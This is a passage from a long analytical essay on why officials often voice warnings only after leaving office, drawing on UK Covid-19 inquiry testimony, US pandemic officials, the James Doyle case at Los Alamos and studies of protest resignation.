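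Hardly anyone with power over budgets saw the results. Ministers took no part, the Cabinet Office only observed and the Treasury did not attend. Davies read the report and assumed that Public Health England, the agency that wrote it, would complete the work. She did not take it to Hunt, then health secretary, because he was busy and the job seemed done. Hunt later complained, according to openDemocracy, that the exercise closest to a Covid-style pandemic "got very little attention in the grander scheme of things". Even Alice had its limits as a rehearsal. Cameron pointed out that the imagined disease killed about 35 percent of those who caught it but infected few people.

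Exercise Cygnus, which Letwin's officials had told him about, took place in October 2016, three months after he left office. About 950 people spent three days rehearsing the response to a severe influenza pandemic. In the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Transcript of Module 1 Public Hearing on 21 June 2023* (2023), Hunt recalled that the scenario began with 200,000 to 400,000 people already dead. The organisers then asked him to approve emptying every intensive care bed in the country so that the nurses could save more lives elsewhere, though many of the patients would have died. He refused and stopped the exercise, and afterwards he worried that he had let his colleagues down.

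Hunt did not ignore pandemics, and after Cygnus he secured new protocols so that a health secretary would not have to make that decision. But the exercise focused his attention on that choice. He told the inquiry that nobody had asked how to stop the disease before it killed hundreds of thousands of people, and that he wished he had challenged this. He stressed that he was speaking with hindsight and had not thought this at the time.

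The minutes of a ministerial meeting in February 2017 support his account. The meeting was private, so Hunt could have raised any doubts he had about the whole approach. He told the prime minister and his colleagues that the health service was extremely good at responding to emergencies. He drew three lessons from Cygnus: on who should decide about access to hospital care, on emergency legislation and on coping with large numbers of bodies.

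The report on Cygnus circulated within government in July 2017 but was not made public at the time. It concluded that Britain's plans, policies and capability were not sufficient for the extreme demands of a severe pandemic. Hunt said that he and his colleagues had read this as a finding about one scenario, in which the disease was already everywhere. By June 2020 the government had fully dealt with eight of the report's 22 lessons and partly with six others.

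Hunt and Hancock both told the inquiry that completing the list might not have helped much, because none of it was about stopping a pandemic. That view is convenient for two men who ran the department responsible for much of the work, and it is too sweeping. One lesson on the list was to develop a way of assessing social care capacity, and Hancock says in his written evidence that when Covid-19 arrived nobody knew how many care homes were operating in the country.

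### Cameron and Osborne

Cameron doesn't fit the complaint about officials who wait until they retire. In June 2015, after the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, he said publicly that the world would face another such outbreak and that the next virus "could be more aggressive and more difficult to contain". He announced a vaccine research network, with £20 million to start it, and a rapid reaction unit to help countries with epidemics. The following year Letwin set up a system for spotting new diseases around the world. (Letwin has heard that officials may have folded the team back into a larger one after he left, though he has no documents to confirm it.)

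So Cameron voiced a general worry about pandemics while in office and acted on it, but he did not worry about one particular kind of disease. He told the inquiry that the government had looked at influenza, which spreads easily, and at diseases such as Ebola and MERS, which are very deadly but spread less well. It had not asked about a disease that passed quickly between people with no symptoms and killed a smaller share of those infected. He had searched the old papers for that question without finding it, and he said he could not explain why nobody had asked it.

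The inquiry's lawyer showed Cameron a note of a meeting that Davies had chaired in March 2015. Under the heading "Clear and present danger", the experts had listed the coronaviruses, including SARS and MERS. Cameron could not recall a conversation about it. He met Davies regularly and spoke warmly of her, so if the point never reached him, a lack of access does not explain why.

Osborne, as chancellor of the exchequer, controlled public spending. Before he took office, the Treasury had estimated that an influenza pandemic would cost about 3 percent of national income, with people off work for a week or two. It had no plan for closing much of the economy for months. When the inquiry asked for its pandemic planning since 2010, the Treasury provided papers about funding a call centre, buying antibiotics and paying for the antiviral drug Tamiflu.

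Osborne said that the Treasury agreed to everything health officials asked for, and that nobody asked it to prepare for a lockdown. He "dearly" wished that someone had. No Western treasury he knew of had made such a plan, and he doubted that anyone in 2012 would have found the idea plausible. He may be right, but a department that waits for requests will not learn much about risks that other departments have overlooked. The Treasury had missed Alice, where officials discussed quarantine, and the inquiry found no sign that it contributed anything at Cygnus.

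Osborne also argued that sound public finances were the best preparation for any crisis, since a government that cannot borrow cannot pay people to stay at home. He denied that his spending cuts had weakened health and social care. Davies, testifying the same afternoon, said that Britain had fewer doctors, nurses, hospital beds and ventilators per person than similar countries, and that no plan would work without that kind of resilience. Their disagreement is partly political, but their regrets also differ, since Osborne's was about a question nobody had asked him and Davies's was about a weakness she thought people could see at the time.

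### Matt Hancock

Hancock became health secretary in July 2018. In his first days, officials told him that pandemic influenza was the government's highest risk, with a 3 percent chance of happening in any year and 750,000 deaths in a reasonable worst case. At that rate, the chance of a pandemic in ten years is about one in four. He wrote "More details please" on the section about emergencies. In *First Witness Statement of Matt Hancock*, he says that the paper he received in reply described the United Kingdom as "amongst the global leaders in preparing for a pandemic", and that this reassured him.

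He worked inside government on one gap he had noticed himself. Britain depended on vaccines made abroad, which he thought other countries might keep for themselves in a pandemic. In October 2019 he asked the Treasury for £200 million to encourage vaccine manufacturing at home. He did little about the other gaps. He told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) that he had known the testing system was small and that the stockpiled antivirals worked only against influenza. He also approved moving staff from pandemic planning to preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal.

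The inquiry's lawyer repeatedly asked Hancock why he had not pursued these gaps in the 18 months before Covid-19. Hancock answered that officials had assured him the system was among the best in the world, and that nobody had recommended building a larger testing system. The lawyer replied that a secretary of state does not need a recommendation. Hancock said he would have acted if he had known that a pandemic was about to strike. That is a poor defence, because governments have to prepare without knowing when a pandemic will come.

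Hancock's larger explanation was that the whole doctrine was wrong. Britain's only pandemic strategy, dating from 2011, was in his view a plan for coping with mass death instead of preventing it. He apologised to the bereaved and said he was "profoundly sorry for each death". The doctrine was flawed, and Hunt and Davies described it in similar terms. But Hancock's evidence does not suggest that he saw the flaw before 2020; he had several of the relevant facts but did not put them together.

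### Groupthink, and advisers who could not dissent

Davies called the cause "groupthink", and Letwin, Cameron and Hunt all took up the word. Groupthink is when agreement in a close group stops its members from testing shared assumptions. The inquiry adopted the term in its first report, in July 2024, and concluded that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic and that the 2011 strategy was out of date and too rigid. It found that ministers had received too narrow a range of scientific opinion and had not sufficiently challenged the advice they received, and that advisers lacked the freedom and autonomy to dissent. It recommended red teams, groups that challenge official assumptions.

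The inquiry's findings describe two problems: groupthink, which keeps people from having doubts, and a lack of freedom for advisers to voice the doubts they may have. Letwin was describing the second when he told the inquiry that officials want their careers to progress, and that being "a frightful nuisance" does not help.

Davies's experience is hard to explain by fear. She said that she had total independence as chief medical officer. Earlier, when ministers disliked her recommendation on research funding, she told them she would resign if they overruled her, and they gave way. But when she asked about SARS and was told it would not come, she did not fight. She was a specialist in blood diseases with an office of at most 13 people, and she relied on others who knew more about infection. She was also spending much of her time on antibiotic-resistant bacteria, which she said kill 1.2 million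 people a year. She seems to have pushed hardest on a danger that was already killing people.

A minister may also find "groupthink" a comfortable explanation, because it spreads the blame across everyone who agreed. The shared belief had some basis, since Davies counted four influenza pandemics in just over a century, and she still thinks Britain must prepare for the next. The error was to assume that a plan for influenza would also work for other diseases.

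Foreign praise reinforced the belief, though sometimes later than the witnesses implied. Hunt cited an index that ranked Britain the second best prepared country, but it came out in 2019, after he had left the health department, so it cannot explain what he did there. He acknowledged that it also warned that no country was well prepared.

### Deborah Birx and Robert Redfield

Two American officials, by contrast, spoke mostly about a pandemic that had already begun. Deborah Birx coordinated the White House's coronavirus task force in 2020. In a CNN documentary in March 2021, two months after Donald Trump left office, she said there was an excuse for the roughly 100,000 deaths in the first surge, but that the government could have prevented many of the rest or reduced them substantially.

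Birx had held much of this view while she was in the job. In an internal report of 2 November 2020, obtained by the *Washington Post*, she told colleagues that the country was entering the most deadly phase of the pandemic and called for much more aggressive action. She had also given some warning in public. That August she said on television that the virus was "extraordinarily widespread", and Trump called her "pathetic". In her 2022 memoir, *Silent Invasion*, she describes how, after White House staff cut material from her reports to state governors, she put it back where they were less likely to notice it.

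The November report makes Birx a well-documented case of an official who dissented privately and also acted from inside. We have mainly her word for the editing, and her account makes her look good. Her judgement about how many deaths were avoidable also partly reflects hindsight, since most of the deaths she was talking about in 2021 came after she wrote the report. But she was already making her central complaint, that the White House was not doing enough, at the time.

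Robert Redfield directed the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention from 2018 to January 2021. In the same documentary, he said that the virus had most likely escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan, and added, "I'm allowed to have opinions now." In March 2023 he told a congressional committee that he had urged Anthony Fauci and other scientists to take this possibility seriously in early 2020, and that they had kept him out of their discussions because of it. Fauci denied excluding him. If Redfield's account is right, he too dissented in private, but his account, like McNamara's of his advice on first use, needs supporting evidence from the time.

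Redfield spoke up on other matters while in office. In September 2020 he told senators that a mask might protect him more reliably than a vaccine, and Trump said the same day that Redfield had made a mistake. Neither Redfield's later remarks nor Birx's show that they thought before 2020 that the United States was badly prepared. The remarks are therefore weak evidence that officials withhold warnings of a future pandemic, though better evidence that they hold back during one.

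### Inattention or suppressed belief?

Unlike the retired nuclear officials, the British ministers had a motive to recall having no doubts. A minister who tells a disaster inquiry that he knew the country was unprepared and did nothing looks worse than one who says officials reassured him. Admitting inattention was embarrassing, but it was safer than saying they had doubts and did not act on them.

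The ministers' account still holds up fairly well because other evidence supports it. Hunt's private remarks in 2017 match what he later said he had believed. The briefings that reassured Letwin and Hancock survive. Nobody produced a letter from any of the ministers arguing that Britain was planning for the wrong disease.

People did have concerns before 2020, though mostly below ministerial level or outside government. Smith raised one in a meeting and Davies raised others. Officials in Hancock's department had described the 2011 strategy as "out of date, unfit for purpose", and in July 2019 Public Health England noted that it had heard nothing from the department about a new one. Hancock said he had not been told of either point. In September 2019, researchers at Johns Hopkins University warned that a fast-spreading respiratory disease, not necessarily influenza, could be difficult to contain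 because people without symptoms might pass it on.

However, Davies agreed that nobody had foreseen or planned for a national lockdown, and the ministers' regrets about it are almost entirely hindsight.

"Lack of attention" is therefore the best description of the ministers, though it fits Letwin and Osborne better than Hunt and Cameron. Hunt spent days on the subject and Cameron gave a speech on it, but both examined the wrong version of the risk. Davies comes closest to having held the concern in office, and she acted on it by asking for Alice. None of this looks like preference falsification. Some of their advisers may have been hiding doubts, as the inquiry's finding about dissent suggests, but the testimony of these six people does not show it.

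Not all of them spoke out after leaving office. Davies said she had kept quiet for most of the Covid-19 pandemic because she no longer saw the data and thought too many people were already commenting without the whole picture. Hunt was still in government, as chancellor of the exchequer, when he testified about his mistakes at the health department. He could be frank about them perhaps because pandemic planning was no longer his job and the inquiry had asked.

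If McNamara remembered correctly, he could not say in public what he thought about first use, whereas Letwin had no comparable opinion to hide. McNamara could also see what was wrong with the war plan by reading it, because it described what the weapons would do. A minister who read the influenza strategy would have found a plan for influenza, and would have had to notice what was missing to see the problem.

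## What keeps serving officials silent?

In 1986 William Astore was a young Air Force lieutenant who worked inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado and supported the test of an anti-satellite missile. He loathed the idea of turning space into a war zone. Unlike Letwin with the influenza plan, he had an objection, but he kept it to himself and hoped the test would go well. He retired in 2005 and began to criticise the military in public two years later. He offered "explanations but no excuses" for the delay in *Why It's So Hard for Members of the Military to Speak Out*, the essay Engelhardt was introducing when he wrote about retirement syndrome.

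### Careers

Astore says officers learn that they will miss out on fast promotions and good postings if they become known for critical comments. Many also hope to double or triple their pay by working for a defence contractor after they retire, and they don't want to endanger that job or a security clearance worth tens of thousands of dollars. He adds that an all-volunteer force attracts few sceptics, and that officers who dissent risk losing the respect of their peers.

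These are one officer's observations, and in 1986 he was far too junior to have stopped the missile programme. Several of the pressures he describes also continue after retirement. Astore still hesitates before publishing, and a retired general who wants consulting work has much the same reason for caution as before. Only the worry about promotion clearly ends at retirement.

A penalty can also silence people who never suffered it. During the Second World War, some American diplomats in China wrote frankly about the Chinese Nationalists, and Senate committees later pilloried them for it. James Thomson, who worked on East Asia at the State Department and the White House from 1961 to 1966, recalled in *How Could Vietnam Happen?* (1968) that diplomats in Saigon had not forgotten those colleagues when they had to describe the Viet Cong's strengths. He wrote that the State Department made virtually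 no effort to bring back the experts it had purged.

### Collective responsibility and the law

British ministers also work under collective responsibility. They may argue in private, but once the cabinet has decided, every minister must defend the decision in public or resign. In March 2007 Nigel Griffiths resigned as deputy leader of the House of Commons to oppose the renewal of Britain's Trident nuclear force. The imaginary defence minister who lost the argument over missile alert, then praised the policy in parliament, was following the same rule. The rule lets ministers argue more freely in cabinet because nobody will quote them afterwards, but it also prevents the public from knowing whether a minister who defends a policy agrees with it or argued against it.

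Secrecy law restricts which details officials can disclose. In the United States, many people with access to secrets must sign an agreement to let the government review their writing before publication, and the duty continues after they leave. Confidentiality agreements can restrain staff at AI companies in a similar way. In 1977, the former CIA officer Frank Snepp published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it for review. The government did not base its case on any secrets in the book, yet in 1980 the Supreme Court ordered him to hand over what he had earned from it. Because these rules also bind former officials, they cannot explain why someone speaks out soon after retiring, though they help explain why such warnings often lack detail.

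The US Constitution gives officials little protection for what they say as part of their jobs. Richard Ceballos, a prosecutor in Los Angeles, wrote a memo telling his superiors that a sworn statement used to obtain a search warrant contained serious misrepresentations. He said they punished him for it. In *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that he had written the memo as part of his job, not as a citizen, so the First Amendment did not protect him from discipline. Public employees who speak as citizens on a matter of public concern have some protection, but courts weigh their interest in speaking against the employer's need to run an efficient service.

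The Constitution may therefore protect a government scientist less for warning of a danger in an internal memo than for making the same point in a letter to a newspaper. Justice John Paul Stevens, dissenting, called it perverse to give employees a reason to go public before speaking frankly to their superiors. The majority answered that employers need control over official work and that other laws protect whistleblowers. But those laws mostly cover lawbreaking, waste, abuse and specific dangers. They seldom cover policy disagreements, such as an official's belief that a lawful nuclear policy might end in disaster.

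### The effectiveness trap

Some officials stay silent because they hope to do some good. Thomson called this the effectiveness trap. He described effectiveness as a mixture of training, style and connections, and wrote that the most ominous thing colleagues can whisper about an official is that he is starting to lose his effectiveness. To preserve it, officials give way on some issues so that people will listen to them on later ones. Thomson saw this in both young men and senior officials whose wealth, fame and place in history were already secure. The same reasoning deters officials from resigning, since by staying they might at least prevent a few bad things.

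Astore gives the example of General Harold K. Johnson, who considered resigning in protest over the Vietnam War but decided he could achieve more as a serving four-star general. Johnson later deeply regretted staying.

Thomson also described how the White House made its dissenters comfortable. Colleagues encouraged George Ball, the under secretary of state, to act as devil's advocate on Vietnam. He argued his case from time to time, everyone felt that the other side had received a fair hearing, and the escalation continued. President Johnson is said to have greeted another doubter, Bill Moyers, as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". Thomson admitted that he enjoyed being called his employer's "favorite dove". Because doubters understood the war's critics, they also had the job of placating them. Thomson prepared a White House pamphlet called *Why Vietnam*, and tried and failed to get a question mark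 added to the title.

Thomson, too, went public only after leaving government. He began teaching at Harvard in 1966, before he published this essay, according to the Overseas Press Club of America, which gave it an award. He conceded that matters might have got worse faster if Ball had kept quiet or left earlier.

Staying in office sometimes works. In October 1973 President Nixon ordered the dismissal of Archibald Cox, the Watergate special prosecutor. The attorney general, Elliot Richardson, resigned, and his deputy, William Ruckelshaus, left too. Robert Bork, the next in line, dismissed Cox and stayed because he feared that another departure would cripple the Justice Department. Shapiro (1976), in *Book Review*, credits Bork with keeping the investigation running and appointing a new prosecutor under workable rules. But Shapiro also credits Richardson and Ruckelshaus with helping to force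 Nixon to surrender his tapes, so it is hard to say what Bork would have achieved without them.

Suppose an official wants to take nuclear missiles off high alert. She thinks she has a 5 percent chance of changing the policy this year if she stays in her job and keeps quiet in public. She thinks speaking out would give her a 2 percent chance and end her influence, so she stays silent. A year later the missiles are still on alert and her odds are the same, so she stays silent again.

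If her figures are right, this isn't foolish. A 5 percent chance each year gives her about a 40 percent chance of success over ten years. In the other 60 percent of cases, she retires with the missiles still on alert. She can no longer change the policy from inside, but an article might have a 1 percent chance of helping, so she writes one, even if she hasn't changed her mind or become any braver.

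The 5 percent is the weak point in her reasoning, because she chose it herself and it flatters her. If she is always saving her influence for later, it may be worth nothing. Years without success should lower her estimate, but only slowly. Suppose she starts out thinking her yearly chance is equally likely to be 5 percent or zero. Her average estimate is then 2.5 percent, still above 2. It would take eight years without success to bring it below 2 percent, and McNamara served for only seven. The calculation also leaves out what could happen while she waits, which matters a good deal when the danger is an accidental nuclear war.

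### Ten officials who agree

Officials also watch one another. Suppose ten officials all think the alert policy is dangerous, and each will say so in public once enough of the others have. The boldest needs nobody to go first, the next needs one other person, the next needs two, and so on up to the most cautious, who needs nine. Once the boldest speaks, the second joins her, then the third, until all ten have spoken.

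If the boldest official were slightly more cautious, so that she too needed one person to speak before her, all ten would stay silent. A prime minister would see unanimous alarm in the first case and apparent contentment in the second, although all ten hold the same opinion in both.

A gap later in the sequence silences fewer people. If the boldest official is willing to start but the fourth will speak only after four others have, instead of three, then three officials speak, seven stay silent, and the three look like a minority.

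If ten officials share a concern but stay silent, each may conclude that she is alone and want even more colleagues to speak up before she does. An official who praises a policy she dislikes, which Kuran calls preference falsification, also gives her colleagues false evidence about what she thinks. If the boldest official retires, she can speak without waiting for anyone, but her nine former colleagues may not follow, because they still don't know what would happen to someone who spoke while in office.

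Some resignations have come in clusters. George Kenney left the State Department in 1992 in public protest over American policy in Bosnia, and Marshall Harris, Jon Western and Stephen Walker followed in August 1993, all diplomats in their thirties (The Intercept, 2017). In early 2025 the federal prosecutor Danielle Sassoon resigned rather than drop corruption charges against the mayor of New York. At least six more prosecutors resigned within days, according to *Public servants with nearly 450 years of experience have resigned in protest*, a count by the Washington watchdog group CREW. Neither cluster proves that one person's example moved the others, since the diplomats were all watching the same war and the prosecutors were all involved in the same case.

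### When silence is right

Silence is sometimes part of the job. If the commander of a country's nuclear submarines said that he would never fire, an enemy might believe him and take more risks. Allies might look for other protection, as McNamara feared NATO's members would. A finance minister who admits that the currency will soon fall enriches speculators, which is one of the cases Shapiro gives for executive secrecy. A health official who exaggerates an outbreak could send frightened people to hospitals that need the room. Governments also need blunt advice, which many advisers will give only in private, as the Supreme Court recognised in *United States v. Nixon* (1974).

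Generals have a further reason to stay silent. In a democracy, elected civilians decide policy, and an officer who campaigns against them uses the prestige of the armed forces to influence the decision. *To Resign or Not Resign* (Lee, 2012), an Air War College paper, describes the debate over whether officers should resign in protest. Richard Myers, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and the historian Richard Kohn hold that even a threat to resign "directly assaults civilian control of the military". They predict that presidents would respond by choosing generals for loyalty instead of competence. Andrew Milburn, a Marine lieutenant colonel, replies that a professional officer has a duty to oppose a policy he believes is wrong, and that criticism from retirement carries less weight than a public resignation. Kohn thinks Milburn's rule would destroy the trust between officers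 and the civilians they serve.

Don Snider, a retired Army colonel, takes a position between them. He would rarely permit dissent, and he asks how grave the issue is, whether it falls within the officer's expertise, what the officer is sacrificing, whether the dissent comes promptly and whether the officer is sincere. He treats a gap of months or years between the cause and the protest as a reason to suspect other motives. Most of the retired nuclear officials would struggle to pass that test, though it is unfair to anyone who sincerely changed his mind later.

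Lee's preferred model is General Eric Shinseki, who led the Army before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. When Congress asked how many troops Iraq would need after a successful offensive, he eventually said several hundred thousand. The defence secretary, his deputy and the vice president rebuked him. Shinseki had a legal duty to advise Congress as well as the president, so answering elected civilians truthfully did not undermine civilian control. That duty allows an officer to answer a legislator's questions, but it doesn't justify starting a public campaign.

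The reasons for silence are more convincing when they protect a particular fact for a limited time than when they cover a whole subject indefinitely. The minister only has to keep the secret about the currency until Monday. A commander who says he would refuse to fire may weaken deterrence, but saying that warning computers sometimes give false alarms reveals little that an enemy could use. Zuckerman published his doubts about battlefield nuclear weapons in 1962 while advising the British defence ministry, so the subject could be discussed publicly even then.

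It is also fair to ask what silent officials did in private, since those who cite the value of confidential advice should have given some. Wanting to avoid alarm does not justify false reassurance. Officials who tell the public that a danger is small have already decided that people can hear about it, so they cannot cite the risk of panic as a reason for silence when the evidence gets worse.

### James Doyle

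James Doyle wrote his article against nuclear deterrence in his spare time while he worked at Los Alamos. The laboratory's rules did not require him to submit it for review, but he did, and the classification office cleared it. He had reason to be careful because, he says, a manager had told him after an earlier article that the laboratory would in future check such writing for "message and political content" as well as secrets. Another manager read a draft of the new article and, as Doyle recalls, told him to balance it with arguments for nuclear weapons.

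The journal *Survival* put the article online on 1 February 2013. Within a week the laboratory's chief classification officer decided that it contained secrets, overruling three trained reviewers who had found none. Officials then demanded Doyle's home computer so they could erase his drafts. The Center for Public Integrity reports that he gave in after they told him he would lose a day's pay for each day he refused. They suspended his main security clearance for a month and later withdrew his access to intelligence on foreign nuclear programmes. On 8 July 2014, a day after the Center asked the government about the dispute, he learned that he was losing his job.

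Los Alamos said that it had let James Doyle go for lack of funding, not because of his writing, and that his loss of access to intelligence was routine. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Letter to the Department of Energy Regarding Termination of Dr. James Doyle* (2014), which many other groups also signed, called the funding explanation suspect because the laboratory had kept hundreds of other employees whose work was short of money. But Doyle's former supervisor, who respected him, said that funding for his kind of expertise had been hard to find for some years.

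People also disagree about whether the article contained secrets. The Energy and State departments upheld the classification ruling, but several former White House officials saw nothing sensitive in the article. Doyle is not allowed to discuss it, so outsiders cannot judge the disputed passage. An internal review found that he had acted in good faith and followed the rules, and that the classification guidance was vague and confusing. It found no evidence, however, that anyone had infringed his intellectual freedom. His whistleblower claim failed because the official who heard his appeal decided that a debatable complaint about classification did not amount to exposing a substantial violation of the law.

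It is reasonable to infer retaliation from the timing and the earlier warnings about his message, but nobody has proved it. His colleagues could draw a lesson from the case either way. Afterwards, senior officials urged that laboratory staff submit for review anything they wrote on subjects related to their work, even if they wrote it in their own time.

### Nancy Messonnier

Unlike Doyle, who had written as a private citizen with no power over policy, Nancy Messonnier was speaking for her agency. She directed the centre for respiratory diseases at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and on 25 February 2020 she briefed reporters on the new coronavirus. The United States had 14 confirmed cases, not counting people the government had brought home from abroad. According to the CDC (2020) transcript, she said that containment had largely worked so far, but that the virus would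 spread in American communities. "It's not so much a question of if this will happen anymore," she said, but of when, and of how many people would become severely ill. She warned that disruption to everyday life might be severe. That morning, she added, she had told her children that the family needed to prepare, and had asked the local school superintendent about plans for online teaching.

Her colleagues had helped write the script, and the CDC's communications office had approved it. In an interview with the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis (2021), she said they had deliberately made the message personal to get the public's attention. American share prices fell about 3 percent that day, though they had fallen at least as far the day before. Larry Kudlow, the president's economic adviser, said on television that the United States had contained the virus and that this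 was "pretty close to airtight".

Messonnier learned that President Trump was angry. Over the next few days she spoke briefly by phone with Redfield, the CDC's director, and Alex Azar, the health secretary. She remembered being upset after the call with Azar. When the committee's lawyers asked what the two men had said, a lawyer from the health department objected, and she declined to answer.

It is unclear what consequences Messonnier faced for her warning. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *Messonnier, Birx Detail Political Interference In Coronavirus Response*, a digest of a *Washington Post* story, links her briefing to limits on the agency's media appearances. Messonnier, however, testified that she knew of no action against her employment and that nobody had told her to tone down her language. Her role as the agency's spokesperson shrank in March, when the White House took over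 much of the public communication, but she was not aware that her warning had caused this. The health department began reviewing her scripts around the end of February. She could not give the exact day, so the reviews may have started before the briefing or in response to it.

She had left the CDC by the time of the interview, so she no longer had a post there to protect. The calls are the best evidence of whether anyone punished or threatened her, but their contents remain private. Her colleagues' experience points to wider pressure. Gumbrecht and Small report in *House committee releases new evidence from investigation into Trump administration interference* that CDC officials asked to hold briefings on masks and on cases in children and were refused. Anne Schuchat, the agency's second in command, agreed that many of them had felt "muzzled". The Day's *CDC officials describe intense pressure,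 job threats from Trump White House* covers a later House report, which described a threat to take control of the agency's scientific reports.

Another health official, Rick Bright, fared worse, losing his post as head of the government's biomedical research agency in April 2020. That May, hours before Bright testified to Congress about the slow response to the virus, Trump wrote that Bright should no longer be working for the government, according to The Intercept (2020).

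Under *Garcetti*, Messonnier's briefing would have had no constitutional protection, because giving it was her job. Yet she kept her position at the CDC for more than a year, while Doyle, who wrote as a private citizen, was out of work within eighteen months.

### Why so few resign in protest

An official who cannot speak in the job can resign and say why, but few Americans do. The political scientist Edward Weisband and the international lawyer Thomas Franck studied twentieth-century resignations in *Resignation in Protest* (1975). They counted a resignation as a protest if the official criticised the government loudly, clearly and by name between six months before leaving and two years after. Their figures are in Shapiro's review.

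| | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Share of those resigning who protested in public | 8.7% | 53.8% |
| Protesters who later regained an equal or higher post | 3% | 45.2% |
| Quiet resigners who later regained an equal or higher post | 20% | 41.7% |

Weisband and Franck attributed the gap to British ministers' seats in parliament. A British minister who resigns is still a member with a platform, allies and a chance of returning to office, while an American cabinet secretary who resigns returns to private life. Thomson had made the same point seven years earlier, noting that American officials have no backbench to return to. Weisband and Franck wanted a constitutional amendment that would fill the cabinet with sitting members of Congress.

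Shapiro was unconvinced and raised good objections to the statistics. A protester may fail to return to office because the other party wins the next election, or because he is sick of government. An official who resigns quietly may just be tired of Washington. Thomas Jefferson left George Washington's cabinet in 1793 without public criticism, then led the party that defeated the policies he opposed, yet by this method he would count as someone who kept silent to avoid trouble. Shapiro also argued that protest matters more in Britain because the opposition there has no independent Congress to question the government. British officials who resign in protest can also hold back. When Anthony Eden resigned as foreign secretary in 1938, he condemned the prime minister's policy but kept silent about the incident that led to his departure, the rejection of a secret approach from President Roosevelt.

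The 8.7 percent also leaves out everyone who disagreed and stayed, so it cannot show how often officials suppress an objection. It does support the belief that officials in the United States face serious consequences for protesting, and those who believe this will act on it whether or not the statistics are sound.

Leaving quietly is a common compromise. General Ronald Fogleman retired early as head of the Air Force in 1997 after losing confidence in his civilian superiors, and he timed his departure so it would not look like a protest. Lee thinks this protected civilian control but left many junior officers feeling abandoned.

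An official the president needs can sometimes threaten to resign without having to give up the job. In the mid-1980s the Reagan administration planned lie detector tests for officials with access to highly classified information. Secretary of State George Shultz told reporters that he would resign the day the government told him it did not trust him. The White House soon backed down, according to a Brown University discussion of when officials should resign.

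Protest resignations have since become more common. Clark (2022), in *Should We Stay or Should We Go*, counts more than a hundred principled resignations by federal officials in Trump's first term. CREW found 72 public ones in the early months of his second. But the officials in CREW's count left because someone had asked them to do something they believed was illegal or contrary to their oath. Officials worried about catastrophic risks rarely face such a request. Missiles stay on alert, or a stockpile stays too small, under a policy that began before they arrived, so they have no new order to refuse and no clear point at which staying becomes harder to defend.

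### What the experts leave out

Officials can object to a policy only if they can imagine a different one, and they rely partly on experts to do so. The political scientist Benoît Pelopidas thinks nuclear experts narrow the options before officials see them. In *Nuclear Weapons Scholarship as a Case of Self-Censorship in Security Studies*, he defines self-censorship as setting unnecessary boundaries on scholarly discussion. He considers it especially harmful in nuclear scholarship because secrecy already limits what the public can find out, and because governments that modernise their arsenals are committing today's children to live with nuclear weapons.

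If respected scholars treat abolition as unserious, officials will find few detailed plans for it and plenty of advice on managing the existing force. They may then reject abolition as impossible, although no one has shown that it is. This differs from the effectiveness trap because these officials have no dissent to save for later. It is closer to the groupthink over pandemic influenza, except that the shared assumption starts among outside specialists.

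Money is one possible cause. Egeland and Pelopidas examined 45 institutions, and all of them acknowledged funding from contractors or governments that espouse nuclear deterrence. This shows a conflict of interest across the field, but not that the money changed what anyone wrote. Many experts may have considered abolition and rejected it because they think inspectors could never verify it or rearmament would be too easy. A boundary is "unnecessary" in Pelopidas's sense only if the arguments for it are poor, so his case depends partly on who is right about disarmament. Doyle's experience is better evidence on this point than the funding figures, since he remembers managers asking him to change the argument before anyone mentioned secrets.

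The events that officials choose to learn from can also limit which policies they consider. In *How dawn turned into dusk*, Pelopidas, Taha and Vaughan argue that just after the cold war, governments and experts came to see Iraq's hidden weapons programme as an example of the danger ahead, but treated the breakup of the nuclear-armed Soviet Union as unrepeatable or no cause for worry. This made it seem urgent to stop new countries from getting the bomb, and made the arsenals of existing nuclear powers seem less important. A defence secretary who took office in 1994 could have worked hard on stopping the bomb's spread for three years without any adviser presenting abolition as an option.

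## Do people speak after leaving because they are free to, or because they changed their minds?

In 2014, Barack Obama told an audience in Austin, Texas, that he could speak bluntly because "I don't have to run for office again." He was still president and had more than two years left. *Out of Office, Out of Step?* (Schönenberger, 2024), a study of outgoing members of Congress, opens with the remark. It also suggests the simplest explanation for retired officials' warnings, which is that they held the opinion all along and no longer face a penalty for voicing it. But this can only explain warnings from officials who already held the opinion. Letwin could have left office free of any pressure to stay quiet and still had nothing to say about coronaviruses, because he might not have had a view on them.

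### Five explanations

Suppose again that a retired defence minister publishes an article calling high-alert missiles dangerous. If she thought so in office but feared for her job, she is speaking now because she is free to. If she has since read something that persuaded her, she has changed her mind. A policy she reasonably thought safe may also have become dangerous since she left, perhaps because the rival country's warning satellites broke down. Or she may feel guilty about having kept the missiles on alert, or want historians to think well of her.

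The apparent link to retirement may also be a selection effect, a false impression that arises because we notice only some cases. A few ministers may always worry about missiles, and we may hear about this one because the ministers who aren't worried don't write articles.

| Explanation | When officials should speak | What else we should find |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom from penalties | Soon after leaving, or after the last job that depended on silence | The same view in their old papers |
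| New beliefs | At any time, after new evidence or a new argument | Earlier statements on the other side, including some from retirement |
| A changed world | Around the same date, whenever each of them left | Serving colleagues changing their private advice too |
| Guilt or reputation | Late in life, or when critics attack their record | A focus on their own decisions |
| Selection effect | At no particular time | Many retired colleagues who stay silent or disagree |

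Both explanations can be true at once. A minister who changes her mind in retirement still needs the freedom to say so. That freedom would explain why she speaks, even though what she says would come from her new belief.

### How long they waited

If freedom alone were the cause, officials should speak soon after they leave. Most of the best-known Americans didn't.

| Official | Left office | Spoke out | Wait | Age when speaking |
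|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robert McNamara | February 1968 | Spring 1982, on first use | 14 years | 65 |
| Lee Butler | February 1994 | October 1996, on abolition | Nearly 3 years | 57 |
| William Perry | January 1997 | January 2007, on abolition | 10 years | 79 |
| Sam Nunn | January 1997 | January 2007, on abolition | 10 years | 68 |
| George Shultz | January 1989 | January 2007, on abolition | 18 years | 86 |
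| Henry Kissinger | January 1977 | January 2007, on abolition | 30 years | 83 |

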